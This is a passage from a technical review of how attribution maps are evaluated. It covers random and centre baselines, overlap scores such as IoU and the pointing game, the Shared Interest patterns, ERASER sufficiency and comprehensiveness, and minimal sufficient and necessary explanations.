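where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For 16 words with four annotated, this gives 0.37. The sentence pairs in one of DeYoung and colleagues' datasets have about those proportions, and random scores reached 0.357 there.

On CoS-E the chance level is much higher. DeYoung and colleagues averaged ten runs with random scores and compared the result with three attribution methods:

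| Scores | AUPRC on CoS-E |
|---|---|
| Attention | 0.606 |
| Random | 0.594 |
| Gradient | 0.585 |
| LIME | 0.544 |

The 0.606 for attention is the highest AUPRC that any of the three methods reached on any of the seven datasets, but random scores on that dataset were only 0.012 lower, and the other two methods did worse than random. Without the random row, the 0.606 would look like the benchmark's best agreement with human highlights. On a set of medical articles, attention had a lower AUPRC of 0.506, but the AUPRC for random scores was only 0.014.

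LIME's maps scored below chance on CoS-E but were still informative about the model. Removing the words LIME ranked highest lowered the predicted probability about three times as much as removing random words did. The model may have relied on words that people did not highlight.

The formula predicts about 0.35 for a text of CoS-E's average length, far below the measured 0.594. Something else in the calculation must raise the figure, perhaps the choice of which words count as part of the text. The safest way to find the chance level is therefore to run random scores through the same code as the real maps.

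### Why a random map is too weak for images

Photographers tend to make their subject large and put it in the middle of the picture. A map that always highlights the middle will therefore beat a random map, even though it uses no information from the classifier or the picture. An attribution method that beats a random map may only be highlighting the middle too.

Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods on eight image networks, first with the pointing game. The boxes covered 59% of the image, so a random peak should land inside one 59% of the time, and the measured rate was 61%. On ResNet50, eight of the eleven methods that apply to it scored at least 0.92. Grad-CAM scored 1.00 on three other networks. Nishankar and colleagues attribute such scores to compact maps weighted towards the centre, whose peak rarely falls outside a large central box.

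They then replaced the box with the object's exact outline, and the peak with the share of attribution mass inside that outline. The chance score fell to 0.18. Grad-CAM's three perfect scores became 0.51, 0.55 and 0.60, and no method scored above 0.60 on any network. These scores are still well above chance, but a centre map would have to be scored the same way to measure how much of the margin comes from where objects usually are.

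Two other studies from 2026 did include such a map. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) used a video classifier and 300 clips in which boxes mark the hands and objects. Its salient set was the top quarter of the cells in each clip. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) examined a detector of AI-generated photographs on 200 product photographs that an AI tool had partly edited. The annotation was the region the tool was asked to change, so it does not show what a person would give as evidence, but its location and size are enough to test the controls. The study measured average precision over pixels, which is AUPRC for an image.

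| Study and measure | Random | Centre | Integrated gradients | Best map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trędowicz and colleagues, pointing game | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Trędowicz and colleagues, IoU | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Kuturin and colleagues, average precision | 0.170 | 0.462 | 0.180 | 0.466 |

On the video clips, integrated gradients looked respectable compared with the random map, but it tied with the centre map on the pointing game and clearly lost to it on IoU. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, lost to the centre map on both measures. Only two methods beat the centre map on both, and their IoUs of 0.35 and 0.33 were barely above its 0.32.

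The video figures also fit the formulas above. A random peak hit a box 44% of the time, so the boxes covered roughly 44% of the frame. With a quarter of the cells salient, the expected IoU is 0.25 × 0.44/(0.25 + 0.44 − 0.11), or 0.19, which matches the random map's score. The highest possible IoU for boxes of that size is 0.25/0.44, or 0.57, so the best map's 0.35 should be compared with 0.57 rather than 1.

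In the edited photographs, the best map and the centre map scored about the same on average, with confidence intervals that overlapped almost entirely. On the 58 photographs with small edits, the best map scored higher (0.336 against 0.290). On the eight with the largest edits, the centre map scored higher (0.925 against 0.743), because a very large region almost has to include the middle of the photograph. Results for small objects are therefore more informative about an attribution method than an average over all sizes.

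Other controls can beat the centre map. Kuturin and colleagues also tried a map of the edges in each photograph, which depends on the picture but not on the detector. It had the highest pointing-game score, 0.650, compared with 0.560 for the centre map and 0.605 for the best attribution method that produced usable maps for all 200 photographs. In the video study, which used instructional videos with a marked step, the centre map's highest-scoring frame fell inside the step in only 7% of clips, compared with 44% to 52% for random scores. Kuturin and colleagues therefore compare each method with whichever control does best on each measure. They count a method as better only if the confidence interval for its average advantage per image lies above zero.

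Researchers who compare maps with human gaze face the same problem, because people look near the middle of almost any picture. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) uses a Gaussian blob at the centre of the image as its baseline, with a width of a quarter of the image, and reports each model's margin over it. It also reports a corrected score, which measures how well a map ranks the places where people looked in this image above the places where they looked in other images, so that a map gets no credit for just highlighting the centre. For boxes or outlines, a similar control would be the average of the annotations from all the other images, which captures any positional bias in the dataset, not just a preference for the centre.

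Christian and colleagues used maps computed from the image alone, including one that marks places that differ from the rest of the image. When people described a scene, this map matched their gaze about as well as the attention of the best of the four captioning networks did. A map can therefore agree with people by marking what stands out in the image, and a control that ignores the image would not detect this.

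### What to report

Many papers omit information needed for these comparisons. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) defines mean IoU using a threshold θ but does not give its value in the main text, and its results tables include neither a random nor a centre map. On photographs of men and women, it reports an IoU of 0.13 for Grad-CAM and 0.34 for integrated gradients, but Grad-CAM scores higher on the pointing game, 0.31 to 0.21. Readers cannot tell whether the IoU gap comes from where the maps point or from how many pixels each map has above θ.

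A paper that reports overlap scores should give:

- the threshold rule, its exact value and the average size of the salient set for each method
- the annotated share of the inputs, both its average and its spread
- scores at several thresholds, and separately for small and large annotations
- the scores of random maps with equally large salient sets, run through the same code
- for images, the scores of a centre map or the average annotation from other images, and of an edge map
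- the average difference per input between each method and the best control, with a confidence interval

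## Sorting predictions by overlap and correctness

To decide which predictions in a large set to inspect, Boggust and colleagues group them by how the attribution map overlaps the annotation and by whether the model was right. Their system, Shared Interest, distinguishes eight patterns, four for correct predictions and four for incorrect ones.

### The eight patterns

The photographs in the table come from ImageNet, with maps from LIME. The review comes from the beer dataset, with a map from integrated gradients.

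| Pattern | Prediction | Overlap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | Right | High IoU | "Trailer truck": the map covers almost the whole box |
| Sufficient subset | Right | High SC, low GTC | "Tractor": the map highlights a tyre |
| Sufficient context | Right | Low IoU | "Snowmobile": the map highlights a helmet |
| Context dependent | Right | High GTC, low SC | "Streetcar": the map highlights the streetcar and the tracks |
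| Confuser | Wrong | High IoU | Label "moped", prediction "motor scooter" |
| Insufficient subset | Wrong | High SC, low GTC | Aroma rating 0.6, prediction 0.3: the map highlights "vague" and "odor" in the aroma sentence |
| Distractor | Wrong | Low IoU | Label "moped", prediction "church": the map highlights a church in the background |
| Context confusion | Wrong | High GTC, low SC | Label "trailer truck", prediction "harvester": the map includes the field beside the truck |

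Each pattern can help a reader decide what to check next. Confuser cases often reveal doubtful labels, such as an image labelled "moped" that could equally show a motor scooter. Sufficient context cases can reveal correlations in the training data. In one review, the network predicted the aroma rating correctly, but the map highlighted "zilch", which the reviewer had written about the taste. Boggust and colleagues take this as a sign that ratings for different aspects are correlated, and that the network may have learned to predict one aspect from another.

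For the reviews, a prediction counts as right if it is within 0.05, or a quarter of a star, of the reviewer's rescaled rating. Suppose the reviewer's rating is 0.9 and the map covers the aroma sentence exactly. If the network predicts 0.86, the review is human aligned. If it predicts 0.84, the review is a confuser, although the two predictions differ by only 0.02.

When a prediction is wrong, the map and the annotation refer to different classes, because Boggust and colleagues compute the map for the class the model predicted, while the annotation marks the object named by the label. Suppose a network predicts "church" for a photograph that contains a church and a moped but which ImageNet labels only "moped". A faithful map should highlight the church and have almost no overlap with the moped. Calling this a distractor suggests that the network failed to recognise the moped, but it may have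 recognised both.

The shape of the annotation can also affect which pattern a prediction is assigned to. One photograph, labelled "shopping cart", shows two whippets sitting in a cart. The network predicted "whippet", and the map highlighted the dogs' faces. Boggust and colleagues list this as an insufficient subset. That pattern requires a high SC, and SC is presumably high here because the dogs are inside the box around the cart. If the annotation had followed the cart's outline and excluded the dogs, the same map would have had a low SC and the prediction would have been a distractor.

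### Low IoU covers too much

IoU cannot exceed GTC or SC, so a prediction with a low GTC or a low SC also has a low IoU. Taken literally, the definitions therefore also count every sufficient subset and every context-dependent prediction as sufficient context. Among wrong predictions, they also count every insufficient subset and every case of context confusion as a distractor.

Suppose a model gets 100 photographs right. In 30 of them the map highlights a small part of the object, in 20 it covers the object and a lot of background, and in 10 it misses the object completely. The other 40 are human aligned. A literal count of sufficient context would include all of the first three groups, or 60 photographs, although the map misses the object in only 10. A reader might conclude from that count that the model gets most of its right answers from the background.

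Using a stricter cut-off for "low" IoU than for the other two scores reduces the double counting but doesn't remove it. A map with a single salient pixel on a large object has an SC of 1 and a GTC and an IoU of almost 0, so it counts as both a sufficient subset and sufficient context under any reasonable cut-offs. The README for the code that Boggust and colleagues released gives no cut-offs and no rule for a prediction that fits two patterns.

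Their examples suggest they meant maps that overlap the annotation little or not at all. The helmet barely touches the box around the snowmobile, and one of their case studies describes sufficient context as a salient set disjoint from the annotation. The simplest fix is to require both low GTC and low SC for sufficient context and distractors. The ambiguity does little harm in the Shared Interest interface, where users can sort predictions by score, because maps that miss the annotation have an IoU of 0 and come first in ascending order. It matters when a paper reports how many predictions follow each pattern.

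### Middling scores

Boggust and colleagues recommend choosing the cutoffs for "high" and "low" from the distribution of scores, separately for each attribution method and threshold rule, rather than using fixed values. Whatever the cutoffs, many predictions will fall between them and fit no pattern.

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, needed clearly separated groups of maps for an experiment. For both GTC and SC, they called 0 to 0.25 low, 0.35 to 0.65 medium and 0.75 to 1 high, and left out maps with scores in the gaps. Besides maps that cover too much and maps that cover too little, they added a group with partial alignment, in which both scores are medium.

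The 100-cell map from the discussion of thresholds shows how easily the choice of threshold can move a prediction between these groups. Suppose the prediction is correct. With a cut-off at the mean, SC is 0.45 (medium) and GTC is 0.90 (high), which fits no pattern. With as many salient cells as annotated ones, both are 0.75 and the prediction looks human aligned. At one standard deviation above the mean, it again fits no pattern. At two, SC is 1.00 and GTC is 0.25, so it is a sufficient subset.

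Even the human-aligned result is uncertain, because the definition requires a high IoU. When SC and GTC are both 0.75, IoU is only 0.60. If SC and GTC are equal, both must be about 0.86 for IoU to reach 0.75. Applying one cut-off to all three scores therefore leaves some maps with high SC and GTC unclassified.

The same thing happens with real maps. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models*, trained three networks to recognise drowning from post-mortem CT scans. Four radiological technologists marked signs of drowning, such as fluid in the airways, on 150 images from 25 test cases. The researchers compared these marks with the original Score-CAM maps, then with only the most strongly activated parts of those maps. The table gives the medians.

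| Network | Map | SC | GTC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Original | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| AlexNet | Strongest part | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| VGG16 | Original | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| VGG16 | Strongest part | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | Original | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | Strongest part | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

AlexNet's attributions go from overlapping moderately with the annotation to falling mostly inside it and covering only part of it. VGG16's go from covering most of the annotation and much outside it to partially aligning with it. The networks and their predictions are the same in both rows.

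Zeng and colleagues warn that the networks' predictions may be unreliable, because about 30% of the salient area was irrelevant for AlexNet, 40% for VGG16 and 80% for Inception-ResNet-V2. The VGG16 figure matches only the stricter threshold. On the original maps, the irrelevant share was 63%. They also found less overlap in the networks that classified better, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.94 for AlexNet, 0.97 for VGG16 and 0.98 for Inception-ResNet-V2, and suggest overfitting to a small dataset as a possible reason. Three networks are too few to establish a trend. The Inception-ResNet-V2 maps were also so coarse that they covered the whole annotation and much more, which would look like reliance on context even if the network used only the annotated signs.

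### What "sufficient" means in these names

In Shared Interest, "sufficient subset" means only that the salient set covers a small part of the annotation and little else, and that the prediction was right. It does not mean that the subset passed a masking test. The network that recognised the tractor was given the whole photograph. With everything except the tyre masked, it might predict "car wheel" instead, which would show that the tyre was not sufficient.

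The name "sufficient context" has the same weakness. Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that their scores inherit the errors of the attribution method, but calling the context sufficient is a claim that only a masking test could support.

The label "insufficient subset" is even more misleading for the beer reviews. Boggust and colleagues built the salient set by restoring words until the network could make its prediction confidently from those words alone. The target must have been the network's own answer, although an early version of their paper describes it as the correct class, because the network predicted 0.3 for the review with "vague" and "odor" while the reviewer's rating was 0.6. If so, the procedure picked these two words because they were enough for that answer, and they were insufficient only in the sense that the answer was wrong.

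The network also had access to better evidence when it predicted 0.3, because the aroma sentence contains "caramel malt" and "noble hops", which Boggust and colleagues read as positive. Neutral names such as "right, map inside the annotation" and "wrong, map inside the annotation" would be clumsier, but they would describe what the scores measure.

### A dermatologist and a melanoma classifier

Boggust and colleagues tested the patterns in three case studies. In the half-hour session with the dermatologist described earlier, they showed lesion images from each pattern and let the dermatologist choose what to look at next. The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on malignant and benign lesions, was 0.822.

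The dermatologist agreed with the predictions in the sufficient-subset group but worried that the map left out parts of the lesion with signs of cancer.

A more serious problem was that some sufficient-context images contained artefacts that, in this dataset, appear only with benign lesions. A classifier can rely on such an artefact to predict "benign" correctly every time on the test images, but it would fail in a clinic where the same artefact appears next to a melanoma. The dermatologist tolerated a few images with a salient set off the lesion, but found too many to keep trusting the model.

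That reaction is reasonable, but the session is weak evidence about the method because it involved only one dermatologist and one classifier. Boggust and colleagues plausibly suggest that someone looking at randomly chosen images might have missed the problem or not known how common it was, but they had no second dermatologist look at random images for comparison. The number of bad maps is also hard to judge without knowing how often LIME patches would miss a small lesion by chance. A more direct test of the artefacts would be to paint over them in the benign images and see whether the prediction changes.

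### A researcher and the beer reviews

The second participant had helped develop sufficient input subsets (SIS), a method that searches for a small set of features that is enough for the model's decision. In a 45-minute session, this researcher used Shared Interest to go through SIS results on beer reviews, this time for networks that predict the appearance rating.

Most of the reviews had a high SC, meaning that nearly all the words SIS selected were in the passages about appearance. Many were specific to appearance, such as "red", "copper" and "head". The researcher found this reassuring, and had calculated an equivalent of SC when first developing the method. But a high SC depends on both the network and SIS, so it can't show that either one works properly unless we assume something about the other.

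The session also turned up problems that the researcher had not noticed, or had noticed only slowly, while reading through a long unsorted file of reviews:

- Some right predictions needed only the word "beautiful". The researcher thought that such general praise should not be enough to tell appearance from other aspects.
- In some wrong predictions, too, the network had relied on general praise. Boggust and colleagues file these under "insufficient context", which is not one of their eight patterns. They would be insufficient subsets if the praise was inside the annotation and distractors if it was outside.
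- In some sufficient-context reviews, the annotation was incomplete or wrong. The researcher had never spotted an annotation error in this dataset before.

High SC can show that the evidence is in the right place, but not that the network uses it for the right reason. In the "beautiful" reviews, SC is 1 because the word is inside the annotated passage, so sorting by overlap puts them among the reviews that the network seems to handle properly. Yet the network may be responding to praise of any kind.

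The finding is still better supported than the one about melanoma. SIS runs the network on the selected words with the rest masked, so "beautiful" was enough for the network's decision under that kind of masking. The LIME maps of the skin lesions had no such check. But the researcher was evaluating their own method, and one expert's discoveries in 45 minutes can't show how much time the patterns would save other people.

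### Drawing regions on a photograph

In the third case study, Boggust and colleagues drew regions on a photograph of an otterhound with a person and treated each region as the annotation. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they computed an attribution map and scored its overlap with the region. The interface then listed the classes with the highest scores. This study had no outside participant and did not use the eight patterns.

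| Region | Top classes |
|---|---|
| The dog's face and body | Three dog breeds, none of them otterhound |
| Only the head, or only the snout | Dog breeds |
| The person's hat | Sombrero, cowboy hat, bonnet |
| The person's hand | Cleaver, notebook, space bar |
| The stone wall | Classes associated with rocks, such as cliff |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that the network has learned about backgrounds and about objects other than the labelled one. The most interesting example is the hand, because ImageNet has no class for hands. People often hold cleavers and notebooks in photographs, so the network may rely on a hand to recognise these objects.

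This makes it easy to come up with hypotheses, since it needs no existing annotations. But a ranking of 1,000 classes always has a top three, even if the network gives all three almost no probability. If the map for "cleaver" falls on the hand, then the hand's pixels affect the "cleaver" score the most, according to the attribution method, but this doesn't show that a hand would make the network predict a cleaver. To find out, someone could take photographs of cleavers that the network recognises, mask the hands and run the network again.

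### Comparing networks by their average overlap

Later studies have mostly kept the overlap scores and dropped the eight patterns. In *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023) compared two attention-based networks with two convolutional ones. They used 100 ImageNet photographs, five from each of 20 classes, and masks that combined several people's judgements of which parts mattered. They computed maps with Grad-CAM and XRAI, a method that scores whole regions. The table gives the mean IoU.

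| Network | Type | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | Attention | 0.264 | 0.079 |
| CaiT | Attention | 0.101 | 0.082 |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 0.216 | 0.197 |
| EfficientNet-B6 | Convolutional | 0.189 | 0.221 |

According to the abstract, the convolutional networks agreed more with people under XRAI, and the attention-based networks agreed more under Grad-CAM. The table clearly shows the first result but not the second. Under Grad-CAM, Swin-T has the highest IoU and CaiT the lowest, and the two attention-based networks average 0.18, compared with 0.20 for the convolutional ones. The difference between Swin-T and ResNet-101 was also not statistically significant.

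Swin-T's score drops from first place to last when the attribution method changes, even though the network and the photographs stay the same. Someone who used only one method could have drawn a confident conclusion about whether Swin-T relies on the same parts of a photograph as people, without seeing that the conclusion depended on the method.

SC and GTC help explain why the IoUs are so low. For all four networks and both methods, the mean SC was higher than the mean GTC. For a single image, SC divided by GTC equals the size of the human annotation divided by the size of the salient set. The salient sets were therefore generally smaller than the annotations, and this difference in size accounts for part of the disagreement.

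In *Explanation Alignment*, published online in 2025, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan also averaged overlap over whole datasets, using IoU and the pointing game. In one experiment, they added a small coloured square to the corner of pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network on pictures in which the colour identified the digit, and another on pictures with random colours. On test pictures where the colour was informative, the first network was right 99.6% of the time and the second 98.1%, so the network with the shortcut looked better on accuracy alone. With random colours, the first network's accuracy fell to 46.1%.

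The shortcut was visible in the overlap scores, without the second test. The highest-scoring pixel was on the digit in 4.8% of the pictures for the first network and 69.9% for the second. The mean IoU with the digit was 0.087 for the first network and 0.294 for the second. An IoU of 0.294 would look poor on its own, and is informative here only because it can be compared with the first network's.

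Unlike building a special test set, this kind of check does not require anyone to guess the shortcut in advance. But it worked because the square was outside the digit. If Bang and colleagues had coloured the digit itself, the map of a network that used only the colour could have fallen entirely inside the annotation, as the beer network's map did with "beautiful".

### How people judge the same maps

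People are more tolerant of maps that cover too much than of maps that cover too little, although the eight patterns treat the two errors symmetrically. Zhao and colleagues had 90 participants, about half of them students, judge 60 Grad-CAM maps each. They showed nine versions of each map with different display settings and asked which ones captured the object faithfully. Participants accepted an average of 3.59 versions when the map covered too much and 2.41 when it covered too little.

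The preference for maps that cover too much was stronger for heatmaps and contour lines than for plain masks. Heatmaps and contours apparently let viewers discount the fainter areas around the object, while a mask shows every salient pixel alike.

Participants judged only whether the map fitted the object, not whether they trusted the model, and most had little or no background in AI. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who looks for shortcuts by eye, because the maps that people accept more readily have a high GTC and a low SC. These maps include the surroundings, where a shortcut such as the streetcar's tracks would be. Sorting by SC from lowest to highest puts them first, regardless of how acceptable they look.

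## Testing a set of features by keeping it and by removing it

Only masking can show whether the tyre was sufficient or necessary for the prediction "tractor". Researchers score such tests in several ways, some for a single set of features and others for a whole ranking of them.

### The ERASER scores

For text, many researchers use the formulas from DeYoung and colleagues' ERASER. Let m(x) be the model's probability for the predicted class given the full text x, and let r be the set of words under test. Then m(r) is the probability of the same class given only those words, and m(x∖r) is its probability given the rest of the text.

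sufficiency score = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness score = m(x) − m(x∖r)

Both scores measure a fall in probability, but a good set of features has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for a full review, 0.85 for the highlighted words alone and 0.30 for the rest. The sufficiency score is 0.05, so the highlighted words alone produce almost the same probability as the whole review. The comprehensiveness score is 0.60, so removing those words cuts the probability by two thirds.

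Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model becomes more confident when the words are removed, which would be odd if they were the reason for its prediction. A negative sufficiency score means that the model is more confident with the words alone than with the whole text, perhaps because the rest of the text contains evidence for another class. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the words that LIME ranked highest had an average sufficiency score of −0.154. That is not really better than 0, because the words alone should reproduce what the model does with the full text, and a large rise in confidence is also a mismatch.

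The scores also don't show whether the decision changed. If the threshold is 0.85, a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 gives a score of 0.10 and changes the decision, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.86 gives a higher score of 0.13 but leaves the decision unchanged.

An attribution map ranks words but doesn't determine how many to test, so DeYoung and colleagues average each score over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words. If removing these amounts lowers the probability by 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.60, the mean fall is 0.27. However, the printed formula starts the sum at k = 0 and divides by six. If k = 0 means removing nothing, it adds a fall of 0, and the result is 0.23. A comprehensiveness average calculated this way cannot exceed 5/6, even if removing the top 1% of the words lowers the model's probability from 1 to 0. In short texts, the result also depends on how the code rounds. For example,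 1% and 5% of a 16-word text are both less than one word.

DeYoung and colleagues adapted sufficiency and comprehensiveness from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019). In that paper, a selection of words is sufficient if it predicts the true label as well as the full text does, and comprehensive if the leftover words predict the label worse by some margin. These conditions concern the information in the words, whereas the ERASER scores measure how one trained model responds to them.

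### Four words and two routes to the same decision

Suppose a model predicts whether a beer's aroma is good from a review containing the words "smells", "rich", "delicious" and "bottle". It outputs 0.95 if "smells" and "rich" are both present. Otherwise it outputs 0.90 if "delicious" is present, and 0.10 if not. An output of at least 0.85 counts as positive. This rule is invented, but "delicious" and "smells rich" come from Carter and colleagues, who found that each phrase was enough for a positive aroma prediction by networks trained on beer reviews.

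An annotator would probably mark "smells" and "rich", because "delicious" describes the taste. The table shows the model's output for this set and four others.

| Set | Output with only this set | Sufficiency score | Output without this set | Comprehensiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smells, rich | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| delicious | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 |
| smells, delicious | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
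| smells, rich, delicious | 0.95 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| bottle | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0 |

The annotation has a perfect sufficiency score but a comprehensiveness score of only 0.05. The model uses the annotated words to reach its output of 0.95, but relies on "delicious" when they are missing. Someone who looked only at the comprehensiveness score might therefore wrongly conclude that the model hardly uses the annotated words.

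Removing words one at a time is even more misleading. Removing either "smells" or "rich" lowers the output by 0.05, and removing either "delicious" or "bottle" does not lower it. An attribution method based on these drops would give "delicious" the same score as "bottle", although "delicious" is enough for a positive decision by itself and "bottle" has no effect. SHAP, which averages each word's effect over every order of adding the words, would give "delicious" 0.53, "smells" and "rich" 0.16 each, and "bottle" 0.

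The set {smells, delicious} is sufficient because "delicious" alone keeps the decision positive, and necessary because removing both words blocks both ways of reaching that decision. Its IoU with the annotation is only 1/3, because the two sets share one word out of three. A set with a low IoU can therefore still explain the decision, and a set can pass both masking tests without being what a person would call the evidence.

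Suppose a different model outputs 0.95 only if "smells", "rich" and "delicious" are all present, and 0.10 otherwise. Its output for the full review is the same, but each of the three words, and each pair of them, now has sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores of 0.85, so the annotation is now necessary but not sufficient.

Carter and colleagues write redundant evidence and jointly required evidence as two functions, in which each gⱼ depends on its own group of words. If a model outputs max{g₁, g₂, …}, any one group can produce a positive decision, so removing one group has little effect. A low comprehensiveness score can therefore mean either that the model did not use the removed words or that the remaining words were enough without them. If a model outputs min{g₁, g₂, …}, a positive decision requires every group, so keeping only one achieves little. A high sufficiency score can then mean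 either that the kept words are irrelevant or that they need the others.

Running both tests resolves some of these cases, but not all. "Delicious" and "bottle" both have a comprehensiveness score of 0, but their sufficiency scores differ, at 0.05 and 0.85. In the first model, however, "smells" alone scores 0.85 on sufficiency and 0.05 on comprehensiveness, much like an irrelevant word, and only a test that pairs it with "rich" reveals its role. We could test all 16 subsets of four words, but a 64-word review has about 18 quintillion.

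### Insertion and deletion curves

Image researchers usually test a whole ranking of pixels instead of one set. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two curves for this. The deletion curve plots the probability of the predicted class as pixels are removed from the image, most important first. The insertion curve plots the same probability as pixels are added to an uninformative canvas in the same order. A good ranking has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

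Each point on these curves corresponds to an ERASER score. If D(q) is the probability after deleting the top fraction q of the features, the comprehensiveness score is f(x) − D(q). If I(q) is the probability after inserting the same features, the sufficiency score is f(x) − I(q). The comprehensiveness score averaged evenly over all fractions is therefore f(x) minus the deletion area, and the sufficiency score averaged the same way is f(x) minus the insertion area, if both tests mask features in the same way. ERASER instead averages over five fractions, which give more weight to small sets and stop at 50%.

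For the first four-word model, the table compares two orderings of the words. Removing single words gives the order "smells", "rich", "delicious", "bottle", with ties broken in that order. SHAP gives the order "delicious", "smells", "rich", "bottle".

| Order and curve | 0 words | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal, deletion | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
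| SHAP, deletion | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Single removal, insertion | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| SHAP, insertion | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The SHAP order is better on both curves, although the other order puts the two annotated words first.

Some papers reverse which areas count as good. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) applies both curves to language models, in steps of 5% of the text. It plots how often the decision flips instead of the probability, so a large deletion area is good and a large insertion area is bad.

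### Sets that are both sufficient and necessary

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) turned the two tests into definitions of a minimal explanation. Let N(x) be the class the network ranks highest for image x.

- A set is a sufficient explanation if the network still predicts N(x) when it sees only that set, and no smaller set inside it has this property.
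- A set is a necessary explanation if masking it makes the network predict something other than N(x), and no smaller set inside it has this property.
- A set is a complete explanation if it passes both tests, and no smaller set inside it passes both.

In the first four-word model, the sufficient explanations are {smells, rich} and {delicious}. The necessary explanations are {smells, delicious} and {rich, delicious}, because a necessary set must include at least one word from each sufficient set. Both necessary sets are also complete, so a complete explanation can contain a word that is not needed for sufficiency, such as "smells" in {smells, delicious}.

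Kelly and Chockler prove that if restoring more of the input never undoes a decision, a property called monotonicity, then every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every necessary set. If two such sets shared no features, masking the necessary set would leave the sufficient one intact, and the decision would not change. So if the helmet alone keeps the prediction "snowmobile" and the annotation does not overlap the helmet, masking the annotation cannot change a monotone network's prediction.

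Real image networks are not monotone, so adding pixels to a sufficient set can change the label. In one of Kelly and Chockler's examples, ResNet50 recognised a ladybug with a confidence of 0.46, and a small set of pixels was enough for the same label. When they added a few more pixels from the same photograph (10 according to the caption, 20 according to the text), the label became "eft", a young newt. With the whole photograph it was "ladybug" again. A set that passes the sufficiency test against one masked background may therefore fail when more of the picture is visible. Kelly and Chockler also define a stricter form of sufficiency, in which the set must keep the label whichever other pixels are visible.

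#### Earlier definitions

Kelly and Chockler cite an earlier definition from logic by Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in which a "prime implicant" or abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that fixes the decision whatever values the other features take. This requirement is much stronger than passing a test with one kind of masking. For example, "delicious" alone would explain a positive decision only if the decision stayed positive even when the word before it was "not".

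Ignatiev and colleagues studied contrastive explanations in 2020. These are minimal sets of features that can change the decision if they take other values while the rest stay fixed. Masking tries only one alternative, so it can miss a change that a different replacement would cause. In 2017, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky and, separately, Fong and Vedaldi also searched for small sets whose removal changes a network's decision. Carter and colleagues, who searched for sufficient sets instead, object that searching for sets to remove can find artefacts that are hard to interpret, and that the result depends heavily on what remains in the input.

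#### Confidence

Keeping the top label is a weak requirement when a network chooses among 1,000 classes. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, ResNet50 recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. A very small set of pixels was sufficient by their definition, although the network's confidence on those pixels alone was only 0.04. The ERASER sufficiency score for that set would be 0.56, which is poor.

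They therefore require the network to reach a confidence of at least δ × c, where c is its original confidence. In the four-word example, the network outputs 0.90 on {smells, delicious}, so that set meets any δ up to 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.947. If δ is 1, the set must include "smells" and "rich" to reach 0.95, and it must include "delicious" to be necessary, so the only complete explanation has all three words.

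For the washbasin photograph, a complete set gave a confidence of about 0.76, compared with 0.6 for the whole image, and the model classified the rest of the picture as "toilet seat". Kelly and Chockler also looked for sets that reproduce the original confidence exactly, which they call 1-complete. For this photograph, such a set contained 82% of the image. The extra pixels lowered the confidence to 0.6, even though the model classified them as a washbasin on their own.

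The written definition of δ applies the confidence requirement to both tests, but the published algorithm checks it only in the test that keeps the set. A network misclassified one photograph as "ox" with a confidence of 0.29, and masking the complete set changed the prediction to "moped" with a confidence of only 0.13.

#### The approximation and its results

Deciding whether a given set meets any of these definitions is co-NP-complete, so an exact search is impractical for an image with 50,000 pixels. Kelly and Chockler use a greedy approximation:

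1. Rank the pixels by importance. Their tool, ReX, does this by masking many combinations of regions and giving credit to those that often appear in combinations that keep the label.
2. Start with a fully masked image and an untouched copy of the photograph.
3. Add the highest-ranked pixels to the masked image and mask the same pixels in the copy.
4. Stop when the first image has the original label with enough confidence and the second has a different label.

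The result passes both tests but may not be minimal, because it depends on the ranking. In the four-word example with a threshold of 0.85, adding words in SHAP order gives {delicious, smells}. Ranking words by the effect of removing each one alone puts "smells" and "rich" first, so the procedure stops only after adding "delicious", and the set has one word more than it needs.

Kelly and Chockler ran the procedure on three networks and three image collections, including about 4,000 ImageNet photographs. It took about six seconds per image on ResNet50. With the ReX ranking, the average sufficient set had 2,173 pixels, or about 4% of the image, compared with 14% for a LIME ranking. With Grad-CAM, the share ranged from 5% on ResNet50 to 61% on Swin-T. Reproducing the original confidence required 53% to 59% of the image, depending on the ranking.

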